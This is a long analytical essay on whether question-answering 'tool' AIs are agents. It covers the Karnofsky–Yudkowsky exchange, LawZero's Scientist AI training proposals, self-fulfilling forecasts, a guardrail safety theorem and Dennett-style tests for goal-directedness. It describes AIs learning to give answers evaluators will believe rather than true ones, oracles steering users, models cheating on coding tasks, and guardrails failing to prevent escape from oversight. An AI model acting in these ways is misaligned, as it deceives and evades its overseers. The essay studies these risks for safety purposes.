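Viliam_Bur's example came out of an attempt to apply Yudkowsky's technique of banning disputed words. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post asked how a tool differs from an agent "if we taboo the words". The commenter had thought that an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals set by someone else, but couldn't see what this meant for machines. A machine ordered to reach a goal and a machine programmed with the same goal seem to do the same thing.

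One reader answered that both kinds of system work out a plan, but an agent executes it and a tool reports it. Another agreed and added that it makes no difference whose goal the plan serves. Someone objected that planning and acting are not always separate, because speaking is also an action, and a very capable program could include the listener's reaction in its calculations, as in the example of the disease. A commenter replied that this would still be an "agent-type architecture", because a tool would choose its answer without considering how the presentation would affect anyone. The same commenter admitted that making this definition more specific would leave less confidence that most powerful AIs would fit it.

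By the end, the readers were using the banned words again, but they had found a question they could state without them: does the program choose what to display by predicting how the user will react? This question is about how the program works, so the exchange did what Chalmers's method of elimination is supposed to do.

### Which part was verbal?

Karnofsky's two sets of instructions differ only in whether the program carries out its plan, so his "agent" is mostly an agent-2. Yudkowsky was mostly worried about agent-3s, systems whose outputs are selected for their expected effects. Karnofsky's tool is not an agent-2, because it never carries out a plan, but it is an agent-3 with respect to the plan, because it selects the plan for its expected effects. Whether it also selects its explanations this way depends on how `report` works.

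This part of their dispute was verbal, because both men could accept this description. Karnofsky's claim that his program isn't an agent is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that the insides of an agent and a planning oracle "would look a lot more similar than the outsides".

But Karnofsky did not use the word consistently. He also said that Google Maps isn't an agent because it doesn't take actions to maximize a utility, which is closer to agent-3. This made it easy to move from "it doesn't carry out plans" to "it has no reason to deceive anyone". The second claim also assumes that the program displays its results by a fixed procedure and doesn't consider how users will respond. Karnofsky specified this in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, writing that the printing and question-answering procedures should not be "driven by a utility function".

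The argument about whether tools "want" things is also largely verbal. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as one could to any set of actions. A participant in *Superintelligence 16* did roughly this, giving it the goal of making the pixels on the user's screen show the shortest route, and very little interest in anything else. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, whether or not it has feelings. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, acknowledges that they don't attribute desires of its own to AI. In this sense of "want", it can't in general be a category error to say that a program wants something, because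 one can test whether it steers. Karnofsky could still be right that his own program wouldn't steer its user.

### What remains without the words

Even without the words "tool" and "agent", Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could still disagree about four things: whether a general system can separate planning from reporting, whether choosing a report puts pressure on its reader, how much safety human approval provides, and how much the expertise required for the two designs overlaps.

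Their most detailed discussion was about separating planning from reporting, with AIXI as the example. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code to carry it out. People could then adjust the program until the policy looked safe. He thought this would allow progress through experiment, without first requiring a complete theory of Friendliness.

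Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, a series of ones and zeros. The programs inside it might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or anything else, so nobody would know how to translate its plans into English. Nobody even knew how to give it a goal about the outside world rather than about its inputs. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps also works from limited inputs and does calculations he couldn't follow, yet still produces a readable map. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its designers had good interfaces for understanding them.

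This disagreement is substantive. Karnofsky was right that programmers can usually stop a system from carrying out its plans, for instance by writing a scaffold that holds every proposed action until a person approves it. But it is much harder to get a faithful account of how the system arrived at a plan. Yudkowsky was right about this problem, and Karnofsky later accepted that he had underestimated it.

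*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the 2025 book, defends a stronger form of separation. It describes language models as "prediction without steering" and says that the parts of AI agents that set goals, plan and execute use traditional, interpretable techniques. This is roughly true of execution, which the scaffold handles. But the model usually decides which actions to propose, and developers train it with rewards for completing tasks. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that outputs shaped by such training are no longer pure predictions. ChatGPT may predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word and still steer it to another ending, because its training discouraged swearing.

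Karnofsky was right that the program he described would not choose its messages to manipulate the user, provided that `report` is a fixed procedure, because the program would then never compare the effects of different messages. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain very complicated plans. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A list of every consequence would never end, so the program needs a way to identify the ones people care about. This makes explanation difficult, but it doesn't show that explanation involves manipulation. A program could choose which consequences to mention by their importance to the user, without predicting what the user will do after reading about them.

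A better argument for Yudkowsky's side concerns how AIs are trained, and Karnofsky made it himself in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a later essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines training an AI by asking it questions and rewarding the answers he judges to be good. He will sometimes reward a false answer that he believes or penalize a true one that he doesn't. The AI could learn to answer honestly, or to give whatever answer he will think is correct. The second strategy earns as much reward when he is right and more when he is wrong, so training favours it in the long run. Adding a panel of auditors doesn't remove the problem, because the AI could then learn to give whatever answers the panel will think are correct.

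This can happen even if nobody writes code that scores messages by their effect on the reader. The argument shows that a system that only answers questions can be under such pressure, which Karnofsky's 2012 argument had given no reason to expect. It doesn't show how strong the pressure would be in practice, because Karnofsky assumes a very capable system and no specific countermeasures.

Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had a precise view about human approval of an AI's suggestions. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what people gain by it but hadn't made much progress on saying it precisely. Karnofsky thought a tool AI would be safe with well-meaning users who accepted checks on their own power. But he told Tallinn it would be "enormously dangerous" in general, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection joked about a program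 that is asked for peace on earth and reports a single action, "press Enter", after which the joke skips ahead two years to a world where only crickets are left.

The value of a person's approval must depend on what that person can check. In 2025, Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* described how OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator handed control back to users when it needed login or payment details. People can often spot a wrong payment, whereas they can't judge an unfamiliar DNA sequence by looking at it. The disagreement is substantive, but it is one of degree, and the answer will differ by task.

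The dispute about expertise was partly verbal. Karnofsky understood Friendliness research as a theory of how to give agents good goals, which a greedy or malicious user of his program would ignore anyway. Yudkowsky thought this definition was too narrow and wanted specialists who could judge the safety of any design. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who uses machine learning to improve sales of oranges couldn't do the same for bananas. Tools and agents would both need a model of the world and a way to identify the user within it. He granted that a program that never modified itself would require less of the mathematics of self-reference.

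Even if they had agreed on what counts as Friendliness research, they could still have disagreed about how much of it carries over. In his later essay, Karnofsky writes that the same basic dynamics apply to AIs that answer questions and AIs that carry out plans, which supports Yudkowsky's position. But safety research has also become more like the experimental work Karnofsky recommended. The field once consisted largely of theorizing, but in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects he would like to see.

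### The complaint about neglect

Karnofsky also complained that the institute had published practically nothing explaining why AGI would have to be an agent. People had often recommended a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro to him, but he pointed out that it defined artificial intelligence as having goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. An argument that begins with this definition can't show that every highly capable program will have goals. The closest he could find to an answer was an older post in which Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think.

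Yudkowsky replied that many people had proposed "obvious" solutions to the dangers of AI, but hardly any had proposed tool AI. Ray Kurzweil, for example, wanted to merge people with machines, and Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. Yudkowsky also denied that most software works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval.

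This dispute was about what the institute should have written, and its outcome has no bearing on whether tools would be safe. Yudkowsky's list is a reasonable defence against the charge of negligence, but it doesn't supply the missing argument, and Karnofsky was right to ask for one.

### What they have said since

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become much more concerned about the risks of advanced AI. The longer document behind that post, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky 2016), gives two technical reasons for putting less weight on tools. Reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and both deep learning and reinforcement learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He had considered both possibilities in 2012 and thought them unlikely.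 He still believed tools had some potential.

But his most important reason was social. He had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments, probably related to the distinction between tools and agents. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researchers making that argument. This was a good reason to stop relying on experts' silence, but it is only weak evidence about whether tools would work. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. According to Clearer Thinking, he focuses on designing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of more capable models.

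In his later essay, Karnofsky says that an AI "aims" at something if it makes calculations, choices and plans selected to reach a particular kind of state. By this definition, the chess program Deep Blue aims at checkmate. In 2012 he had listed another chess program, Rybka, among the software that works like a tool. These statements are compatible because a chess program can select moves that lead to checkmate for a person to play. Karnofsky has changed his mind about what training is likely to produce, and he now uses "aims" to describe something he previously had little reason to name.

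In 2023 a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked who had been right. One participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but noted that people were turning it into agents as fast as they could. On the EA Forum, someone answered the same question by saying that both sides had been "fairly wrong", because AI systems had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The claim that they are non-agentic is now out of date. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agents that companies were promoting by 2025, and models that cheated on programming tasks although neither users nor engineers wanted them to.

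Yudkowsky's argument has also changed. In 2012 he stressed how hard it would be for programmers to write a safe specification, even for a system that only made suggestions. He and Soares now emphasize that AIs are "grown, not crafted", so engineers can't make them docile tools just by deciding to. In his later essay, Karnofsky also assumes that AIs will learn by trial and error. If they are right about how powerful AI will be built, a programmer who chooses `report` over `execute` will let a person see the plan before anything happens, but won't control what the system has learned to aim for.

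## Is an AI that only answers questions an agent?

Early work on oracles was largely about containment. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses how to control and use an AI that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues describe such work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They plan instead to train the AI in containment from the start, so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences.

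A machine that only talks might need containing because people act on what it tells them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an oracle with goals of its own could pursue them by influencing its users' decisions. The paper proposed Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is now developing.

### Both sentences can be true

Genewein and colleagues call a question-answering machine an agent, though one with less control over the world and a narrower channel for acting on it than other agents have. They mean an agent-1, since the machine's text affects its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues deny that their predictor is an agent, meaning an agent-3, because it doesn't select its outputs to achieve goals. A weather service is an agent-1 because its forecasts affect what people do, such as whether they cancel a picnic. It would be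 an agent-3 only if it chose its forecasts to influence those decisions.

Neither group rejects the other's usage. Genewein and colleagues call an oracle an agent, but just before that they describe oracles as systems that "do not pursue goals of their own", and they accept that high capability without agency is possible in theory. Bengio and colleagues granted in 2025 that one may view even a question-answering oracle as an agent, because it interacts with its environment indirectly. This part of the dispute is verbal, because it would disappear if both groups used the numbered terms.

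Both Genewein and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues also warn that an oracle could become dangerous if it aimed to minimize its future prediction error, because it might try to make the world more predictable. The remaining question is whether developers can train a capable predictor without this incentive, which depends on how the training reduces prediction error.

### A forecast that makes itself true

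Suppose an AI publishes a forecast q, the probability that a bank will fail. If q is below 0.5, depositors leave their money in the bank and the true chance of failure is 0.05. If q is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw it and the true chance is 0.99. Researchers call this performative prediction, because publishing the forecast changes the chance of the event.

Suppose also that the AI's penalty is the log loss, the same penalty that developers use to train language models. If the true chance is p, then:

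expected log loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.399 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.365 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 |

Forecasts of a 0.05 and a 0.99 chance of failure are both calibrated, meaning that each matches the true chance once the AI has published it. But 0.99 has a much lower expected penalty, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. An AI that chose its forecast by expected score would therefore publish the 0.99 forecast, and the bank would almost certainly collapse, even if the AI had no goal concerning banks.

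Whether training produces such an AI depends on how it uses the scores. Suppose a program corrects each forecast towards what happened, as if the forecast had not affected the outcome. If it starts at 0.30, 5 per cent of such banks fail and it moves down to 0.05. If it starts at 0.70, 99 per cent fail and it moves up to 0.99. It never compares 0.05 with 0.99. A company that deploys several forecasters and keeps the one with the best average score does make that comparison. It will keep the one that forecasts 0.99, and so selects it partly for how its forecasts affect banks. Both procedures reduce prediction error, but only the company's pushes towards an agent-3.

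Shortening the AI's time horizon wouldn't solve this. Genewein and colleagues mention "myopic" AI, which optimizes for immediate rewards or over short periods, as a possible way to avoid dangerous subgoals. But a system that optimized only its score on this one question would still prefer 0.99.

### LawZero's three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as depending on three factors, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They define goal-directedness, which others define differently, as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal.

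Whether a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, is goal-directed depends on how it is trained. If it learns from the ordinary log loss, it has no preference between categories, because the penalty only measures how well its probabilities fit the observations. If its designers arbitrarily count errors on one category twice, it does have a preference. A chess program also has a preference, since it favours winning over losing.

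On their view, dangerous agency needs all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goals), so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly argue that a very intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances can't affect the world, and that one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but restricts goals and affordances. Its designers restrict both for redundancy, because agency comes in degrees and they may not fully succeed with either.

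The pillars help locate the verbal confusion. An oracle is an agent-1 because it has some affordances, however few. Whether it is also an agent-3 depends on its goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system would have hardly any freedom even in its choice of words, because it outputs only probabilities and each question has a single correct probability. The bank example is an exception, since either of two answers would be correct if published. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that even a pure predictor might in effect choose between self-fulfilling prophecies.

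### Separating claims from facts

Predictors can also pick up goals from the people who wrote their training text. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which means rewriting the training data to include the source of every record.

Each record must be one of two kinds. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act reports that somebody said something, with the source and date. Most text becomes a communication act. For instance, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Remarks that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", also become true records when recorded with their speaker.

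The next step in training is to explain why the records exist. For a record that an author wrote X, a component called the Explainer must list "X is true" as a possible explanation, and it can add others, such as the author's motives. The predictor assigns each explanation a probability. A single fact can explain thousands of records by different people in different languages, which should make it a better explanation than thousands of separate motives. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, Fornasiere and colleagues expect the predictor to learn more about the people making the claims, without necessarily assigning the claims a high probability.

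Users would then ask whether X is true, not what someone would write about X. In this sense, a predictor can forecast agents without being one. It can estimate the probability that a fraudster will lie to an investor without imitating the fraudster. The separation might not work perfectly in practice. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but provide no finished algorithm. They also assume that the predictor will understand factual questions in fields where nearly all its data consist of people's claims. They propose testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

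### Training without consequences

Contextualization deals with goals that come from imitation. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent goals that come from rewards. As Fornasiere and colleagues explain it, nothing in the training signal may tell the predictor whether its answers led to good or bad results in the world. In the 2026 version of the design, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers fix the data. They also choose a prior, which gives every possible theory of the world a starting probability, higher for simpler theories.
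2. Together these determine a target called the Bayesian posterior. Each theory's starting probability is multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The correct answer to a question is the average of the theories' answers, weighted by these probabilities.
3. The developers start with a random network, which has neither much intelligence nor coherent goals.
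4. Training adjusts the network to bring its answers closer to the target. No step may reward or select a network for the effects of its answers.
5. If people later observe what an answer led to, they can add this to the data for a future training run, but not to the current one.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, but one gives a drug a 90 per cent chance of working and the other gives it 30 per cent. A human scientist would probably want an experiment to decide between them. Fornasiere and colleagues say their system would have no drive to find out which is right and would just give the target answer of 60 per cent, the average of the two.

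The predictor may still learn to answer questions about the future, including what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but it can't be rewarded for bringing about one future instead of another. The rule also covers decisions outside the training code, such as choosing between saved versions of a network by how accurate they were after release. The company in the bank example would break this rule, even if each of its forecasters had learned in an acceptable way.

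Bengio and colleagues make the idea precise by swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged. They require training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, the published forecast influences the direction, and the swap exchanges left and right. A predictor that meets the requirement can't steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side must be matched by an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer the number towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. They point out this gap, and also say that it is difficult to check from a system's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

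### Asking about forecasts nobody made

Consequence invariance alone doesn't determine which forecast the AI should publish about the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues take a remedy from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. During training, the predictor gets questions of the form "If your published answer were q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" for different values of q, and never the plain question of whether the bank will fail.

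Each of these questions has a definite answer, which is 0.05 for a published forecast of 0.30 and 0.99 for one of 0.70. The predictor can't improve its score by changing the bank's prospects, because the question fixes the published forecast. Code outside the predictor then searches for values of q for which the predictor's answer is also q, and finds 0.05 and 0.99.

A person still has to decide how the code should choose between the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues require an explicit rule that others can audit, and they allow it to favour the forecast with less predicted harm, which here is 0.05. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, this rule also gives 0.05.

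The two rules can require different forecasts. Suppose an AI forecasts whether a charity appeal will reach its target. An optimistic forecast attracts donors and makes success 99 per cent likely, while a pessimistic one makes it 5 per cent likely. Under the rule against commitment, the AI publishes 0.05 and the appeal probably fails, whereas under a rule against harm it publishes 0.99. Choosing between the rules is a choice about values, but at least it is written down where people can inspect it.

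Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong once published. For example, if the government rescues any bank with a forecast chance of failure of 0.5 or more, the actual chance might be 0.1 for those banks and 0.9 for the rest. Bengio and colleagues let the code pick the forecast with roughly the smallest error, which in this case is 0.5, with an error of 0.4.

The main remaining difficulty is answering the hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues say is an open problem. The AI publishes only one forecast about each bank, so nobody sees what would have happened after a different one. A predictor has to work this out from causal knowledge, such as how depositors behaved in other panics. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. It is unclear how well lessons from these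 situations would apply to a real bank run.

Bengio and colleagues also proposed making forecasts for an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast may be wrong in the real world. If a troubled bank would fail with probability 0.6 without a forecast, publishing 0.6 would start a panic and raise the probability to 0.99.

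### What the safety theorem bounds

Bengio and colleagues try to show that training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They fix some harm, such as the system's escape from human oversight, and assume a guardrail that estimates how much each answer would raise the log-odds of that harm, compared with giving no answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is too large. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p.) Suppose the harm is the bank's failure, and its chance is 0.05 if the AI publishes nothing. Publishing 0.99 would raise the log-odds by about 7.5, while publishing 0.05 would not raise them.

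The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a harmful answer could get through if the predictor underestimates the harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with answering no questions at all.

Their main result, Theorem 5.26, sorts possible predictors into narrow bands according to how far their answers are from the target. At every step of training:

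probability of having a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random starting distribution. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the share in a band. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that the theorem is just algebra once one grants the limit on C. The strength of the safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small.

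They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 harmful messages to each, or 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The authors use this figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because training has no signal that points towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

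The argument also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because the risks added by many answers could each be acceptable but unacceptable in total. The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior's probabilities rather than the true ones, so if the data contain no sign of some hazard, a predictor could pass the test and still cause harm.

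Bengio and colleagues exclude several other risks from the theorem: errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of accurate answers, deliberately corrupted data, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a predictor trained this way might be less capable than rivals that can run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. They reply that ordinary code can do the searching and pass what it finds to the predictor as background for a question. But they concede that their safety argument would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own interactions. Avoiding such training could considerably limit the predictor's abilities, since today's leading systems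 get many of theirs from training with rewards.

They also argue that contextualization need not make a predictor less accurate than a language model. It adds information about sources and removes nothing, so one could in principle recover ordinary next-token predictions from it. They haven't yet tested this. The paper supports a weaker claim than LawZero's statement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Within this design, the training that makes the predictor accurate also penalizes coordinated deception. But the accuracy results hold only as data and computing power grow without limit, so they don't show that the design will keep up with competitors on the same budget.

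The assumption that dangerous predictors are rare is more doubtful. The figure of 10^−20,000 assumes that the 10,000 errors are independent, but they could have a common cause. If one predictor in 100 wrongly classifies a certain manipulative style of message as harmless, that single mistake might lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. The share of dangerous predictors would then be closer to 1 in 100.

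Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a mistaken belief of this kind would tend to conflict with the predictor's other answers, such as those about paraphrases of the same messages, and that training penalizes such conflicts. They also require a substantial share of the training questions to be about harm. But they acknowledge that their estimate of how rare harmful errors are could fail if such errors hardly affect the training penalty.

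A related worry is that a process inside the network might pursue a goal while giving plausible explanations. The authors reply that the goal would either show up in the explanations or require a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare. This reply depends on the assumption in question. If the networks that predict best also tended to pursue goals, C could be large even though nobody had rewarded consequences. The authors accept that training might favour dangerous predictors indirectly, through features such as capability, but think the effect will be small.

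These assumptions are hard to test directly. A newly initialized network almost never predicts well, so researchers can't generate random networks and count the dangerous ones among those with a low penalty. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They offer a simpler result for readers who reject the limit on C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal one, so it will eventually be safe if the ideal one is. That doesn't help much with a real system, because its training has to stop before then.

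One objection is that a predictor can be used inside an agent. Someone could ask it what an expert would do next to achieve a goal, take that step, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025. The predictor would be unchanged, but the whole system would be an agent-3, and also an agent-2 if nobody approved the steps.

They reply that another copy of the predictor could block dangerous requests, alongside security measures and laws. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD. That would prevent the simplest version of the loop, but it would also stop the public from asking for harmless forecasts of what people will do. The restriction would not bind a developer with full access. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to push towards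 autonomy anyway.

Even LawZero's own guarded system is an agent-3 in a limited respect, because the guardrail withholds answers based on their expected effects. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guarded system is sensitive to consequences by design. They care that its criterion is in code that people can read rather than hidden in the network.

### The dispute about training

Even if the two groups stopped using the word "agent", they could still disagree about whether training can produce a highly capable predictor with no tendency to choose answers for their effects. This is a substantive question about training, and it has two parts. The first is whether developers can keep the consequences of answers from influencing training, including through their own decisions about which version to keep. The second is whether that would be enough, or whether goals would emerge anyway because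 they help with prediction.

Genewein and colleagues haven't taken a clear position on either part. They warn about oracles that aim to reduce future prediction error, and Bengio and colleagues designed their training to avoid that aim. The warning could be right about a forecaster that a company keeps for its track record but wrong about a predictor that LawZero trains on fixed data.

Experiments could make one side withdraw some of its claims, which is the criterion in Hirsch's test. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with nearly the same training penalty. Finding many would force them to give up the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since the search might have missed them. As of March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with plans to test each component at increasing scales.

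## What does it take for a system to be goal-directed?

Bengio and colleagues propose searching for predictors with hidden goals, which requires a way to tell whether a system has a goal. Other researchers have proposed tests based on how a system behaves, or how it would behave if its circumstances changed. Most of these tests come from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

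Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance involves tracing the electricity through the computer's circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. The design stance involves following the instructions in its program and assuming that nothing breaks. The intentional stance involves assuming that the computer knows the position and has the goal of winning, then working out which move would be most rational. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance.

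Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we predict that it will go to the cheese. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system, and holds that being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

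An obvious objection is that the procedure works for everything, even a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that the stance gives us no new predictions here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

A thermostat is harder to classify, because an engineer can predict its behavior just as well without mentioning goals. Dennett counts it as a degenerate case and imagines giving it an eye to detect shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The original device could just as easily control the water level in a tank. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything but heating rooms, and makes it more natural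 to say that the device has beliefs about heat.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a clearer dividing line, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and probably no single mechanism covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. Describing the animal as having a goal therefore unites facts that physiology would leave separate. With a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains everything that the supposed goal explains.

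Dennett also discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that Martians could predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, countless other finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. The pattern is that they are all ways of ordering the shares.

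In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he was stressing that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Recent writers still disagree about this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that accepting Dennett's account means giving up on objective measurement. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if attributing agency to a system is useful, perhaps even indispensable, this is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Dennett's later position seems to allow some measurement, since one can count successful predictions, but one still has to decide what to compare that count with.

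### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation says directly which output follows which input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for achieving it. An observer calculates how probable the behaviour is under each kind, averaging over many possible devices and many possible goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

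P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was in front of them. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times more probable than the device explanation did, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9 per cent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. One that ran in circles counted as a device. So did one that followed the walls, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them.

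The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. The device explanation fitted this path better if agents could have only one goal, but the agent explanation fitted far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Because the formula has only these two options, it gave a triangle that moved at random a 92 per cent probability of being a device, though neither explanation fitted it well.

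By this approach, a thermostat is "on the knife edge", because the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". Orseau and colleagues contrast this with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore look like an agent even if it only reacts to the current position.

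### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) on learning that its actions had different effects. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet the definition, because it won't change if the pipe gets wider. The paper objects that the approach of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, since the rock is a perfect device for stopping water if judged only by what it does.

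Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So it should go right. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the numbers are reversed. A mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will try to reach the cheese by setting off to the left, away from it, while a mouse with a fixed habit of walking towards cheese will keep going right.

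The full procedure is roughly as follows:

1. List the relevant variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, identify the mechanism that determines its value, such as how slippery the ice is.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its policy changes.
3. Repeat the test with the system's choice cut off from its effects. If it was adapting for the sake of those effects, it should stop.
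4. Cut off the further effects of each outcome. If the system still adapts to changes in how that outcome comes about, it values the outcome for its own sake.

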